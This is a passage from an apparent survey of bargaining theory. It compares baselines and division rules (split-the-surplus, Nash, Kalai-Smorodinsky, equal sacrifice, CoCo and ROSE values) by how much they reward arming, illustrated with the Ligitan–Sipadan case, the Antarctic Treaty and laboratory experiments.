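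#### What each would have without harming the other

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejected both the natural distribution and the economist John Harsanyi's baseline, the threat point, which counts what each party threatens to do. He instead used the proviso, adapted from John Locke by way of Nozick, which excludes from the baseline whatever a party gained by making others worse off. *Bargaining for Justice* (Hardin, 2009) describes the parties in Gauthier's theory as dividing only what cooperation adds to what each could have produced alone.

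Lehning's *Right Constraints?* quotes Gauthier's argument that a fair procedure gives an impartial outcome only if it starts from an impartial position. Rights therefore come before the bargain in Gauthier's theory, whereas in Buchanan's the bargain creates them. Gauthier's baseline needs no date, and it excludes gains from force that a fixed date would protect. But somebody has to work out what would have happened without the harm. This may be easy for last year's theft, but for a border that has moved several times in two centuries it is close to guesswork, and each party will prefer a different guess.

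A party that has profited from force may also ask why it should accept a baseline describing a situation it was never in. Gauthier answers that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it depends on ideology, entrenched history and differences in technology. Buchanan predicts nearly the opposite, that a settlement becomes fragile as it departs from what the parties could win by force. Each can be right in different conditions. If military technology changes quickly, parties who divide according to strength will have to keep renegotiating, and each will keep investing in its strength for the next round. If one party is likely to stay much stronger, a settlement that ignores its strength will be under constant pressure. A party that expects nothing from cooperation has the least reason to accept the proviso, and Gauthier accepts this, since he thinks the proviso has no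 rationale without the prospect of agreement.

#### Equal division

The designer could also ignore the record and divide equally. Rawls offers an argument for starting there. He imagines people choosing principles for settling their complaints before they know the circumstances in which they will apply. Each should choose as if an enemy were going to assign their place. Since nobody can secure a special advantage, it is reasonable for them to start with equality. Rawls thought they could then allow inequalities that encourage better work and benefit everyone.

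Equal division gives no reward for arming and leaves no date to argue over. Like the complete freeze, it discourages useful investment, because a party that buys a machine gets only half of what the machine produces. It also ignores honest differences in what the parties could do alone, so a party that could produce 60 by itself would turn down 50.

The parties may also disagree about whether to divide the evenings or the payoffs equally. If each musician got half of the evenings, Luke's payoff would be 0.75 and Matthew's about 0.61. Equalizing their payoffs on the same scale would give Luke 9 evenings in every 23. Neither is obviously the equal division, and equalizing payoffs also requires the parties to accept that one unit of Luke's satisfaction is worth one of Matthew's.

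#### The four baselines on one case

To compare the four, suppose that a breakdown on the chosen date would have left A and B with 20 each, but that A had earlier seized 10 of its 20 from B. Only A has armed since that date, and everything it gained by arming came at B's expense. A breakdown today would leave A with 30 and B with nothing.

| Baseline | Payoffs counted (A / B) | Shares of the 100 (A / B) | What arming added to A's share |
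|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo on the date | 20 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 0 |
| Outcome of conflict today | 30 / 0 | 65 / 35 | 15 |
| No gains from harming the other | 10 / 30 | 40 / 60 | 0 |
| Equal division | None | 50 / 50 | 0 |

Only the conflict baseline rewards A for arming. The status quo and equal division give the same shares here because the parties were equally well off on that date. If A could have produced 40 by its own work while B still had 20, the status quo would have given A 60.

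The choice among the remaining three depends mostly on what the parties can establish. The status quo requires a reliable record of one day, Gauthier's baseline requires an agreed history, and equal division requires only an agreed unit. For stopping further investment in threats, the status quo is the least demanding baseline that still respects honest differences between the parties. A designer who also wants to undo old wrongs will need to establish the agreed history.

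### The critical date in territorial disputes

International courts already disregard some acts because of when they happened. In a dispute over territory, the critical date is the day the disagreement took definite shape. A state that plants flags or passes laws after that date usually can't rely on those acts to prove that the territory was its own.

The International Court of Justice (2002) applied the rule to Ligitan and Sipadan, two very small islands off Borneo that both Indonesia and Malaysia claimed. The dispute arose in 1969, during negotiations over the continental shelf. According to Indonesia, the two governments exchanged letters that September promising not to alter the status quo. From 1979 Malaysia published maps that showed the islands as Malaysian, and it later allowed tourist facilities on Sipadan. *Sovereignty Over Pulau Ligitan and Pulau Sipadan (Indonesia V Malaysia)*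 (2008), a note on the case, records that Malaysia developed the island into a scuba-diving resort in the 1980s.

Indonesia argued that nothing either side had done since 1969 was relevant. Malaysia replied that a court could consider later activity if it had begun before that date and continued. The court held that it would consider later acts only if they were "a normal continuation of prior acts" and the state had not undertaken them to improve its legal position. Maintaining an old lighthouse could qualify, but a new law that named the islands for the first time probably would not.

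The court found that no treaty gave either state the islands, so it turned to evidence of which state had acted as sovereign, mainly before 1969. Malaysia relied on the administration of North Borneo, the British-run territory that became part of Malaysia in 1963. North Borneo's authorities regulated turtle egg collection in 1917 and included Sipadan in the list of reserves. They made Sipadan a bird sanctuary in 1933, issued a turtle licence covering both islands in 1954, and built lighthouses there in 1962 and 1963. Neither Indonesia nor the Netherlands, the earlier colonial power, had protested. Indonesia pointed to naval patrols and visits by its fishermen. The court held that the patrols did not show that the naval authorities had regarded the islands as theirs, and that private fishing without official authority did not count. It awarded both islands to Malaysia by sixteen votes to one.

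The case is good evidence that outsiders can apply a freeze long after the date. Thirty-three years later, the judges could still decide from ordinary administrative papers that officials had written with no thought of a trial, and they did not have to value the resort. The purpose test also resembles Elhauge's question of whether a party would have done the same thing without the chance to use it as leverage. The continuity test gives a court something to observe when the purpose is unclear.

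The case is only partly comparable to dividing gains, because the court was deciding who owned the islands and one state got everything. The court also said that very little evidence can be enough for a small uninhabited island if the other state has no better claim. A few turtle regulations therefore decided the whole case, whereas under the split-the-surplus rule, adding a unit to a party's recorded payoff gains it only half a unit. A state that foresaw a dispute would have had more reason to act early, because the critical date is when the claims conflict, which can be after a state begins to expect the dispute.

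The doctrine also excludes acts because they are self-serving, even if they do no harm. Running a diving resort, for example, is closer to buying the machine than to arming. The judges never had to estimate what either state would have had if the proceedings had failed, which is the hardest part of recording a baseline for a bargain.

### The freeze on claims in Antarctica

States can also agree on a freeze in advance. Seven of the twelve original signatories of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959) claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped, as Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* describes. Other states recognised none of the claims, and the United States and Russia still say they have a basis for making their own.

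Under Article IV, a state that joins the treaty does not give up any claim, basis for a claim, or refusal to recognise another state's claim. Nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. There is no exception for continuing activities, and an activity's purpose does not matter. A research station is not evidence of sovereignty, even if a government put it there to mark territory.

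This is close to the complete freeze in the running example, and the treaty meets some of the conditions for such a freeze unusually well. Changing it requires the unanimous agreement of the states entitled to take part in its regular meetings. After thirty years, any of those states could call a conference to review it. If the conference approved an amendment that did not enter into force within two years, a state could give notice to leave, which would take effect two years later. A state that had grown stronger therefore could not quickly reopen the bargain by itself.

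Whatever restraint followed cannot be credited to Article IV alone. Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Article VII gives observers access to every station at any time and requires advance notice of expeditions. These provisions limit threat capacity directly, through prohibition and inspection, whereas a frozen baseline is supposed to work without them.

The treaty also rewards activity on the continent. A state that joined later can take part in the regular meetings only while it carries out substantial research there, for instance by establishing a station. Governments therefore still have a reason to build in Antarctica, but their reward is a say in its management. One solution to the problem of the machine, then, is to keep an investment out of the baseline and reward it separately, in a form that does not depend on harming anyone.

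The freeze does not, however, divide anything. The signatories could agree to it partly because it didn't require them to decide whose claims were valid. Parties who want to divide gains have to settle that question, because a division rule needs a single pair of baseline payoffs. Suppose two states claim the same region, an agreement to develop it is worth 100, and each insists that the record gives it 60 and the other 10. If they split the remaining 30 equally, A gets 75 on its own version of the record and 25 on B's. A clause like Article IV would stop both states from building anything to strengthen their claims, but they would still disagree over 50 units.

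## Division rules that respond less to arming

A frozen baseline requires the parties to agree on a record, which states with incompatible records may never do. The designer can instead keep the current no-deal payoffs as the baseline and choose a division rule that responds only weakly to changes in them. The parties then have less reason to arm and lose less from an error in the baseline.

### Four classical rules

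As before, dA and dB are the no-deal payoffs, and xA and xB are what the parties get from the agreement. Some rules also use each party's best payoff, bA or bB, which is the most it could get from an agreement the other would accept. A gets bA from the agreement that leaves B with only dB. All the rules below choose among agreements that leave no joint gain unused.

| Rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
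| Split-the-surplus | xA − dA = xB − dB | Both parties gain the same amount over their no-deal payoffs |
| Nash | (xA − dA)(xB − dB) is as large as possible | The product of the two gains is as large as possible |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (xA − dA)/(bA − dA) = (xB − dB)/(bB − dB) | Each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made |
| Equal sacrifice | bA − xA = bB − xB | Each party falls equally far short of its best payoff |

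Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in 1975. Anbarci and colleagues trace the equal sacrifice rule to studies of problems in the Talmud, including one about bankruptcy. Under all four rules, each party gets at least what it would get without a deal, so an armed party has no reason to reject the result.

To see how much the rules can differ, suppose A and B are dividing land and cannot pay each other in money. Each party's payoff is 70.7 times the square root of its fraction of the land, so all of the land is worth 70.7 to either party and half is worth 50. The no-deal payoffs and the cost of arming are the same as in the running example. If neither party arms, or both do, their positions are identical and every rule gives them 50 each, but the rules differ when only one party arms.

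| Rule | Payoffs if only A arms (A / B) | What arming adds to A's payoff if B is unarmed | What arming adds to A's payoff if B is armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 62.7 / 32.7 | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Nash | 58.1 / 40.4 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 56.8 / 42.1 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| Equal sacrifice | 53.2 / 46.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Arms cost 10, so they are worth buying only under the split-the-surplus rule. Under that rule, both parties arm and end with 40 each. Under any other rule, neither party would arm, whatever the other party did, and each would keep 50.

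Arming matters least under the equal sacrifice rule because it changes the best payoffs much less than the no-deal payoffs. Before A arms, B would insist on at least 8 per cent of the land, which gives it its no-deal payoff of 20. A could get at most the other 92 per cent, worth 67.8. Once A has armed, B's no-deal payoff is zero and A could in principle take all the land, but the last 8 per cent raises A's best payoff only to 70.7. B's best payoff falls from 67.8 to 64.0. Arming therefore shifts the difference between the no-deal payoffs by 30 and the difference between the best payoffs by only 6.7.

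### Guns and contested land

When the no-deal payoffs are fixed, a division rule that is better for one party has to be worse for the other, so theorists had compared these rules only by how reasonable their principles seemed. Anbarci and colleagues showed that if the parties can arm before the division, one rule can be better for both of them than another.

In their model of contested land, each party also has some secure land and knows the division rule when it decides how much labour to put into guns. Because returns to land diminish, a party with an even chance of winning a fight would rather have half of the contested area for certain. So for any number of guns on each side, each party has a smallest share it would accept instead of fighting. The rest of the area is the largest share the other party could get in a settlement, and it determines that party's best payoff.

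Identical parties build the most guns under the split-the-surplus rule, fewer under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and the fewest under the equal sacrifice rule. Since both parties build the same number of guns, each gets half of the contested land under every rule. Their payoffs are highest under equal sacrifice and lowest under split-the-surplus, because building fewer guns leaves more labour to work the land.

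The explanation depends on the cost and benefit of one more gun when both sides have the same number:

Net benefit of a gun = (extra land it brings × value of land) − value of the labour it uses

When the parties have equal guns and half of the contested land each, land and labour have the same value under all the rules, so the rules differ only in how much extra land another gun brings. Under the split-the-surplus rule, a gun brings its owner more land by raising the owner's no-deal payoff and lowering the opponent's. Under the equal sacrifice rule, a gun can help only by changing the parties' best payoffs. These respond less than the no-deal payoffs, for the same reason as in the land example, and the labour used to make the gun lowers its owner's best payoff. The effect under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is a weighted average of the other two. Each party adds guns until the land the next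 one would bring is worth no more than the labour it takes, and it reaches that point soonest under the equal sacrifice rule.

Anbarci and colleagues left out the Nash rule because they could not compare it with the others algebraically. In their simulations, it behaved most like the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A later paper, *Pre-bargaining Investment Implies a Pareto Ranking*, takes up the same idea under the name "disagreement sensitivity". It models disagreement as a fight in which a player does well only by investing more than average, so players who improve their own position always hurt the others.

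The result requires both parties to expect the rule before they arm. If A expected B to abandon the equal sacrifice rule once the talks began, A would arm for the rule it expected instead. Anbarci and colleagues treat the rule as a social norm, and suggest that diplomats or strike negotiators who condemn threats may help sustain such a norm, even if they also arm. Their model takes the norm as given. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which norms are easiest for a society to sustain, and finds that they can be the Nash rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule or an equal split of money, depending on the technology.

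### Parties of unequal strength

The ranking is less reliable when the parties differ. Anbarci and colleagues could not solve that case algebraically, so they calculated examples with different land, labour and technology on each side. The equal sacrifice rule remained best for both parties unless the differences were substantial. When they were, and the contested land was not very important, the parties sometimes preferred different rules. Neither the split-the-surplus rule nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule was ever the best of the three for both parties.

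Changing the division rule affects both how much the parties spend on arms and who gets more of the land for any given amount of arms. The second effect cancels out between identical parties. Suppose, in the land example, that geography alone gives A a no-deal payoff of 30, while B's is zero. A would receive 62.7 under the split-the-surplus rule and 53.2 under the equal sacrifice rule. Even if A had to waste 5 on arms under the split-the-surplus rule, it would still be 4.5 better off than under the equal sacrifice rule. B would prefer the equal sacrifice rule, which gives it 46.5 instead of 32.7.

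A strong party might prefer to fight. *Bargaining and conflict with up-front investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) studies lawsuits, labour disputes and wars in which the parties invest before they bargain. Once they have invested, a bargain is the efficient outcome, but a party may still prefer conflict. The designer therefore cannot rely on a rule that is less sensitive to threats being good for everyone, and has to get the stronger party to accept it.

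### Countries that could trade

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) extended the comparison to two countries that would trade with each other after a settlement but not after a war. Each country starts with an amount R of a resource such as land, oil or water. It turns some of this into arms, and what the two countries have left forms a pool that both claim. In a war, one country wins the whole pool, and each country's chance of winning equals its fraction of the total arms. In a settlement, the countries divide the pool, each makes a different good from its part, and they trade.

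The gains from trade depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one good can replace the other. A low σ means that the goods are hard to substitute, so each country benefits more from having both. When σ is 2, a country with a fraction s of the pool gets

s + √(s(1 − s))

for each unit in the pool. Half of the pool therefore brings it 1, and so does the whole pool, because a country that owns everything has nobody to trade with. If each country spends G on arms, the pool is 2(R − G). A settlement that divides it equally gives each country 2(R − G), whereas a war gives each an expected R − G.

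When both countries have G, one more unit of arms raises a country's fraction of the total arms by 1/(4G). We can use this to find how much they spend:

- In a war, the extra unit raises a country's chance of winning by 1/(4G), which is worth (R − G)/(2G). It also removes a unit from a pool that the country had an even chance of winning, at a cost of 1/2. The gain equals the cost when G is R/2.
- Under the split-the-surplus rule, each country's fraction of the pool turns out to equal its fraction of the arms. The gain is again (R − G)/(2G). The cost is now 1, because a unit of the pool is worth twice as much when the countries trade, so G is R/3.
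- Under the Nash rule, a country's fraction of the pool rises only half as fast as its fraction of the arms. The gain is (R − G)/(4G) and the cost is 1, so G is R/5.
- Under the equal sacrifice rule, arms do not affect the division, so G is zero.

| Outcome when σ is 2 | Arms per country | Payoff per country |
|---|---|---|
| War | R/2 | R/2 |
| Split-the-surplus | R/3, or 0 in a second equilibrium | 4R/3, or 2R in the second equilibrium |
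| Nash | R/5 | 8R/5 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0 | 2R |

The split-the-surplus rule has a second equilibrium, in which neither country arms. If one country built a few weapons while the other had none, it could claim the entire pool, but it would then have no trading partner and would end up with slightly less than the 2R it gets by sharing. Garfinkel and Syropoulos expect countries that can talk to each other to settle on the unarmed equilibrium, since both prefer it. This equilibrium exists when σ is between 1.5 and 2, but under the Nash rule the countries always arm.

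#### Why equal sacrifice can support unarmed peace

In the land model, a party always wants more land, so weakening its opponent always raises its best payoff. A country that values trade, however, does not want the whole pool. When σ is 2, its favourite division gives it about 85 per cent of the pool, for a payoff of 1.21 per unit of the pool, and leaves the other country with 0.5. If the countries are equally armed, the other country would also expect 0.5 from a war, so it would be barely willing to accept this division. With larger gains from trade, it would get more from the division than from a war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos therefore define each country's best payoff as what it would get from its favourite division, and this payoff does not depend on arms. The equal sacrifice rule then gives each country half of the pool, regardless of how heavily each is armed.

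This reasoning is weaker when one country arms and the other does not. Suppose σ is 2, A has a few weapons and B has none. A is certain to win a war and get almost 2R, so it would refuse B's favourite division, which would give A only R. The best agreement for B that A would accept is an equal split, worth 2R to each. If the equal sacrifice rule used 2R as B's best payoff, instead of the 2.41R B would get from its favourite division, A would receive about 2.19R. A would then gain by arming against an unarmed B, and the unarmed peace would break down.

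The problem disappears if trade is valuable enough. When σ is 1.5, B's favourite division leaves A with about 1.6 for each unit in the pool, while certain victory would bring A only 1. A would accept this division however well armed A was, so arming would not change either side's best payoff. The equal sacrifice rule can therefore support unarmed peace, but under the stricter definition of a best payoff it requires larger gains from trade than Garfinkel and Syropoulos found.

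If σ is above 2, the countries arm under all of these rules. They arm least under the equal sacrifice rule, more under the Nash rule, and most under the split-the-surplus rule, so both do best under equal sacrifice. Numerical work by Garfinkel and Syropoulos suggests that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule leads to less arming than the Nash rule. Garfinkel and Syropoulos also found that these rankings hold when the countries differ moderately in size. When one country is so small that it runs out of resources to spend on arms, it still prefers the equal sacrifice rule, but the larger country may prefer the split-the-surplus rule.

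#### Bargaining more than once

In this model, both countries always prefer a settlement to a war, whichever rule they use and however many arms they have. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that this may not be true if the countries have to bargain repeatedly. The countries cannot commit to a future division, so they may need to arm again before each round, whereas a war might weaken the loser permanently and spare the winner from arming later. In related work on the split-the-surplus rule, Garfinkel and Syropoulos found that countries that bargain repeatedly may choose war even though it ends trade, depending on how destructive war is and how much the countries care about the future. They suggest that the Nash and equal sacrifice rules might make peace easier to maintain under repeated bargaining, but did not test this.

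Repeated bargaining can also make the same rule respond much more to arms. In a model by Skaperdas, the winner of a war keeps the disputed resource for ever, though the war permanently destroys part of it. A settlement divides only the current year's income. If the parties value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, arms have ten times as much effect on the current division under the split-the-surplus rule as they would if there were only one year. The effect is larger because the parties divide one year's income by comparing what each could win for all future years. A long-term settlement could avoid this, but only if the parties could trust each other to keep to it.

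### When the gains are in money

The rules give different results only if the frontier is curved. The frontier is the set of agreements in which neither party can gain unless the other loses. In the land example, it is curved because each additional piece of land is worth less than the one before. In the running example, the parties can share 100 in any proportion, so every unit A gives up goes to B, and the frontier is a straight line.

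On a straight frontier, all four rules are the same. A's best payoff is 100 − dB, because it must leave B with dB, and B's is 100 − dA. The equal sacrifice rule requires

(100 − dB) − xA = (100 − dA) − xB

which means that xA − xB = dA − dB. Since xA and xB add up to 100,

A's share = 50 + (dA − dB)/2

This is the split-the-surplus formula. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same formula because each party's largest possible gain is 100 − dA − dB, so equal fractions of it are equal amounts. The Nash rule also gives this formula because two gains with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

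If only A arms, its best payoff rises from 80 to 100 and B's falls from 80 to 70. Under the equal sacrifice rule, each side gets 35 less than its best payoff, so A gets 65 and B gets 35, the same as under the split-the-surplus rule. A still gains 15 by spending 10. None of the four rules reduces the reward for arming.

Skaperdas notes that this result holds for a broad class of rules that treat the parties alike, and *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* (Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas, 2012) uses it in a model where the parties divide income. This seriously limits the classical rules, because parties who bargain over money are close to this case. For example, firms that settle a lawsuit or divide the profits of a joint venture can usually compensate each other in cash.

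Allowing payments can even make both parties worse off. Suppose that the parties in the land example could pay each other, and that a unit of money was worth a unit of payoff to each. They would divide the land equally, which gives the largest total payoff, 100, and could then use payments to divide that total in any way. Under the equal sacrifice rule, a lone armed party would now get 65 instead of 53.2, so both would arm and end with 40 each. Without payments, they would have stayed unarmed and kept 50 each. Skaperdas describes a similar finding from his work with Syropoulos, in which a larger set of possible agreements can encourage enough extra arming to cancel the benefit of the added options.

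A designer could try to prevent this by banning side payments, but payments are useful when the parties have different needs. A ban is also hard to enforce when the parties have other business with each other, because they can make concessions there instead.

#### Giving arms a smaller weight

A designer can still reduce threat-sensitivity on a straight frontier by building the reduction into the rule. Garfinkel and colleagues study rules of the form

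A's share of the contested income = b × (A's fraction of all arms) + (1 − b) × 1/2

where b is the weight that the parties give to arms. If b is 1, they divide the income in proportion to their arms. If b is 0, they split it equally whatever they have built. When the contested income is Y, each party spends bY/4 on arms and is left with (2 − b)Y/4. The four classical rules all set b equal to the fraction of the income that would survive a fight. If a fight would destroy a fifth of an income of 100, that weight is 0.8, so each party spends 20 and keeps 30.

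A smaller weight would leave both parties better off, but they may not keep to it. If b is 0 and neither party arms, one that secretly built a single weapon could start a fight and take everything that survived. Doing so would be profitable if more than half of the income survived. An equal split is therefore stable only if a fight would destroy at least half of what the parties are contesting. If a fraction f would survive, and f is more than half, the lowest stable weight is

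b = 1 − 2√(f(1 − f))

When a fight destroys a fifth of the income, the lowest stable weight is 0.2. Each party would then spend 5 on arms and keep 45, compared with the 30 it would keep under a classical rule. The remaining arms make a surprise attack less profitable.

In the running example, an equal split would avoid this difficulty. A lone armed party would get 30 without a deal, so it would do better to accept 50. But an equal split ignores honest differences in what the parties could do alone. The designer needs a rule that reduces only the weight given to harm, as the ROSE value is meant to do.

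Garfinkel and colleagues also consider governance, meaning courts, police, treaties and other institutions that keep part of the parties' income out of the contest. If these institutions secured half of the income, the parties would spend half as much on arms under any given rule. Governance does not change the lowest stable weight, which depends only on how much of the contested part a fight would destroy. Governance is less valuable when b is low because there is less arming to prevent.

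### Evidence from laboratory experiments

People may already respond less to no-deal payoffs than the classical rules imply. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had subjects bargain over a sum of money with changing opponents. They drew unequal no-deal payoffs at random and told both subjects the amounts. When either subject's no-deal payoff changed, the outcome moved only about half as much as theory predicted. This happened both when subjects made simultaneous demands and when they bargained freely, and it persisted in later rounds. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could explain the weak response, but risk aversion could not.

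If the parties in the running example behaved like these subjects, arming would raise A's share by about 7.5 instead of 15, and A would not spend 10 on it. However, the subjects received their no-deal payoffs by chance. Someone who knows that the opponent spent resources on arming might resent it and concede even less, or take the threat more seriously.

In the experiment in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017), the subjects chose how much to arm. Each of two players received five units and decided how many to spend on "defense". The rest, plus one extra unit, went into a pot, and the players then made demands on it. If the demands were too large, either player could accept the other's offer. If neither did, a random draw gave one of them the whole pot, with odds that depended on their defense spending.

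Theory predicted that self-interested, risk-neutral players would spend three units each, leaving a pot of 5 instead of a possible 11, and then fail to agree. Across all versions of the experiment, the 107 subjects reached agreement in 40 per cent of rounds, but when they had equal endowments and odds proportional to their spending, they still spent an average of 3.33 units on defence. When one player started with seven units and the other with three, the richer player spent 4.38 and the poorer one 2.12, compared with a predicted three each. Under a different formula for the odds, players with equal endowments spent 3.28 units, less than the predicted four.

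These subjects were willing to compromise once bargaining began, but they still armed beforehand. They may not have expected the other player to compromise. A rule announced in advance could help, because each player would know before arming how little the arms would bring. Neither experiment tests this idea directly, since subjects in both could demand what they liked. Even under a good rule, there is reason to expect some waste. Clarke and Sopher cite a review of 30 contest experiments, 28 of which found that people spent significantly more than theory predicted.

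Trade may not be enough to prevent arming either. In a laboratory game described by Abbink (2019), players could buy weapons in each round, and the better-armed player could pay to destroy almost all of the other's ability to earn. Trade that benefited both players made attacks less likely, but not necessarily costly arms races. This fits Garfinkel and Syropoulos's prediction that countries with much to gain from trade may still arm if the division of those gains depends on their arms.

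## Division rules that disregard the power to destroy

When parties bargain over money, the four classical rules all reward arming by the same amount, because they depend only on what each party would get with and without a deal. They treat a low no-deal payoff for B the same way whether B would have had it anyway or A would inflict it. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the moves behind the payoffs, so the rules below start from a game, which lists each party's possible moves and the payoffs from every combination. Some moves may do harm. The parties can make binding agreements about their moves and can pay each other, and money is worth the same to both.

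### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, split any such game into two simpler ones. In the cooperative game, each party receives the average of the two original payoffs, so their interests coincide. In the competitive game, each receives half of the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so whatever one gains the other loses. A party's payoffs in the two games add up to its original payoff. The CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive value, adds the best result of the cooperative game to the result of the competitive one:

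A's value = M/2 + δ/2

B's value = M/2 − δ/2

Here M is the largest joint payoff any combination of moves can produce, and δ is the value of the zero-sum game in which one player tries to maximize the difference between the two payoffs and the other tries to minimize it.

This is the settlement in Nash's threat model when the parties can pay each other. Economists also derived it in other ways. Kalai and Kalai (2013) point out in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that solutions by Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all coincide in this case.

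*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example in which two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

| Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Profits (1 / 2) | Joint profit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 120 / 40 | 160 | 80 |
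| Airport | Beach | 240 / 200 | 440 | 40 |
| Beach | Airport | 600 / 80 | 680 | 520 |
| Beach | Beach | 300 / 100 | 400 | 200 |

The greatest joint profit is $680, so each vendor starts with $340. In the zero-sum game, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $200 more than vendor 2. Half of that difference, $100, moves from vendor 2's share to vendor 1's, which makes the CoCo value $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2. To reach it, vendor 1 takes the beach, vendor 2 takes the airport, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160. Neither vendor makes a threat in this example, because each would choose the beach anyway without an agreement.

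#### Adding a weapon

Suppose now that only Bob can act, while Alice can do nothing except pay him.

| Bob's move | Bob's payoff | Alice's payoff | Joint payoff | Bob's minus Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit himself | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Help Alice | 20 | 60 | 80 | −40 |
| Fire a weapon | 30 | −90 | −60 | 120 |

If Bob has no weapon, the largest difference he can create between his payoff and Alice's is 40, so the CoCo value gives him 40 + 20 = 60 and Alice 20. He helps Alice, and she pays him 40. With the weapon he can create a difference of 120, so he gets 100 and Alice gets −20. He still helps her, but she now pays him 80. Having the weapon raises his payoff by 40, although firing it would leave him worse off than doing what suits him best. If it could do another 100 units of harm, his payoff would rise by another 50.

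Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value never gives a party less than it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. A party's payoff equals half the joint payoff plus half the difference between its payoff and the other party's. If the other party plays its best strategy in the zero-sum game, the first term cannot exceed M/2, and the second cannot exceed the party's part of the zero-sum value. The party therefore cannot get more than its CoCo value against that strategy, so it cannot guarantee itself more.

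This protects Alice very little, because the weapon lowers the payoff she can guarantee herself from 0 to −90. If the talks failed, Bob would prefer to act in his own interest, which would leave her with 0. Compared with that 0, the CoCo value of −20 violates the participation condition, and Alice should refuse it unless she believes Bob would fire.

#### The axiom responsible

Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. When neither party has private information, five are enough:

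- The parties achieve the greatest joint payoff.
- Adding a constant to a party's payoffs adds the same constant to its value.
- A party whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome gets the higher value.
- Adding a move that only mixes existing moves at random changes nothing.
- Gaining a new move never lowers a party's value.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* traces the reward for threats to the last axiom. Suppose Bob's only option were to fire the weapon, but he and Alice could then agree to raise their payoffs by equal amounts until the total reached 80. Bob would get 30 and Alice −90 without agreement, or 100 and −20 with it. Bob is 120 ahead either way, so the axioms about constants and higher payoffs require his value to be at least 120 above Alice's. With a total of 80, he must get at least 100.

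By the last axiom, giving Bob his other two moves cannot lower his value, so he must still get at least 100, even though he no longer has to fire. Kalai and Kalai use the remaining axioms to show that the option of raising both payoffs equally doesn't affect the value, and a similar argument guarantees Alice at least −20. The only possible result is therefore 100 for Bob and −20 for Alice.

The essay objects to the step that gives Bob his other moves. Alice might well pay a large sum to someone whom nature had forced to fire, but that does not mean she should pay as much to someone who could do something else.

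Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom by arguing that an arbiter should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because more options can raise the total. Bob, for example, gains 20 by revealing his helpful move, since the CoCo value would give him only 40 if he hid it. But the axiom applies equally to the weapon, which adds nothing to the total.

### The ROSE value when one party acts

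Diffractor, who wrote the essay, later proposed the ROSE value, which stands for random-order surplus extraction. When only Bob can act, it has a simple form:

Bob's value = the greatest payoff he could get for himself

Alice's value = M − Bob's value

Alice pays Bob just enough that helping her is as good for him as doing what he would otherwise choose. In practice, she might add a cent so that he has a reason to accept.

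| | CoCo value (Bob / Alice) | ROSE value (Bob / Alice) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the weapon | 60 / 20 | 40 / 40 |
| With the weapon | 100 / −20 | 40 / 40 |

The weapon does not change the ROSE value because firing it gives Bob less than 40 and does not increase the greatest joint payoff. If Bob could use it to steal something, so that firing gave him 50, his ROSE value would rise to 50 and Alice's would fall to 30. Alice would then compensate him for the 10 he gave up by not stealing, however much the theft would have harmed her.

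The drawback is that Alice receives the whole gain from cooperation. Bob gets 40 whether or not he can help her, so he would not spend anything to discover a way of helping. He has the same problem as the baker who could not recover the cost of the bread. Kalai and Kalai describe a game in which one player can give up $1 so that the other gets $101. The CoCo value gives each player $50, which Kalai and Kalai consider natural and consistent with experiments. The ROSE value only reimburses the first player's dollar, leaving the players with $0 and $100.

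#### Why no other rule works in this case

Diffractor proves that, for this simple case, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies five premises. We can follow the proof using Bob's weapon as an example.

1. Start with a different game, in which Bob can either help Alice, for 20 and 60, or press a button that gives them 40 each. The first premise is that each party gets at least what it can secure. Bob can secure 40 by pressing the button, and Alice gets at least 40 whatever he does. Since the greatest joint payoff is 80, each must get exactly 40.
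2. Give Bob the power to destroy any part of either party's payoff at no cost to himself, on top of whatever else he does. The premise of threat resistance is that this power changes nothing, so the result is still 40 each.
3. Add Bob's two missing moves. He could already produce 40 and 0 by pressing the button and destroying 40 of Alice's payoff. He could produce 30 and −90 by pressing it and destroying 10 of his own payoff and 130 of hers. The third premise is that duplicate moves change nothing, so the result remains 40 each.
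4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. The fourth premise is that Bob cannot gain by losing moves, so he gets at most 40. He can still secure 40 by suiting himself, so he gets exactly 40.
5. Bob now has only the three moves in the original game. The fifth premise is that the parties waste nothing. They can still reach a joint payoff of 80 if Bob helps, so Alice gets the other 40.

The proof works for any set of moves. The new button always gives Bob his best payoff and Alice the rest of the largest joint payoff. Bob could reproduce any move that was worse for Alice by pressing the button and destroying something.

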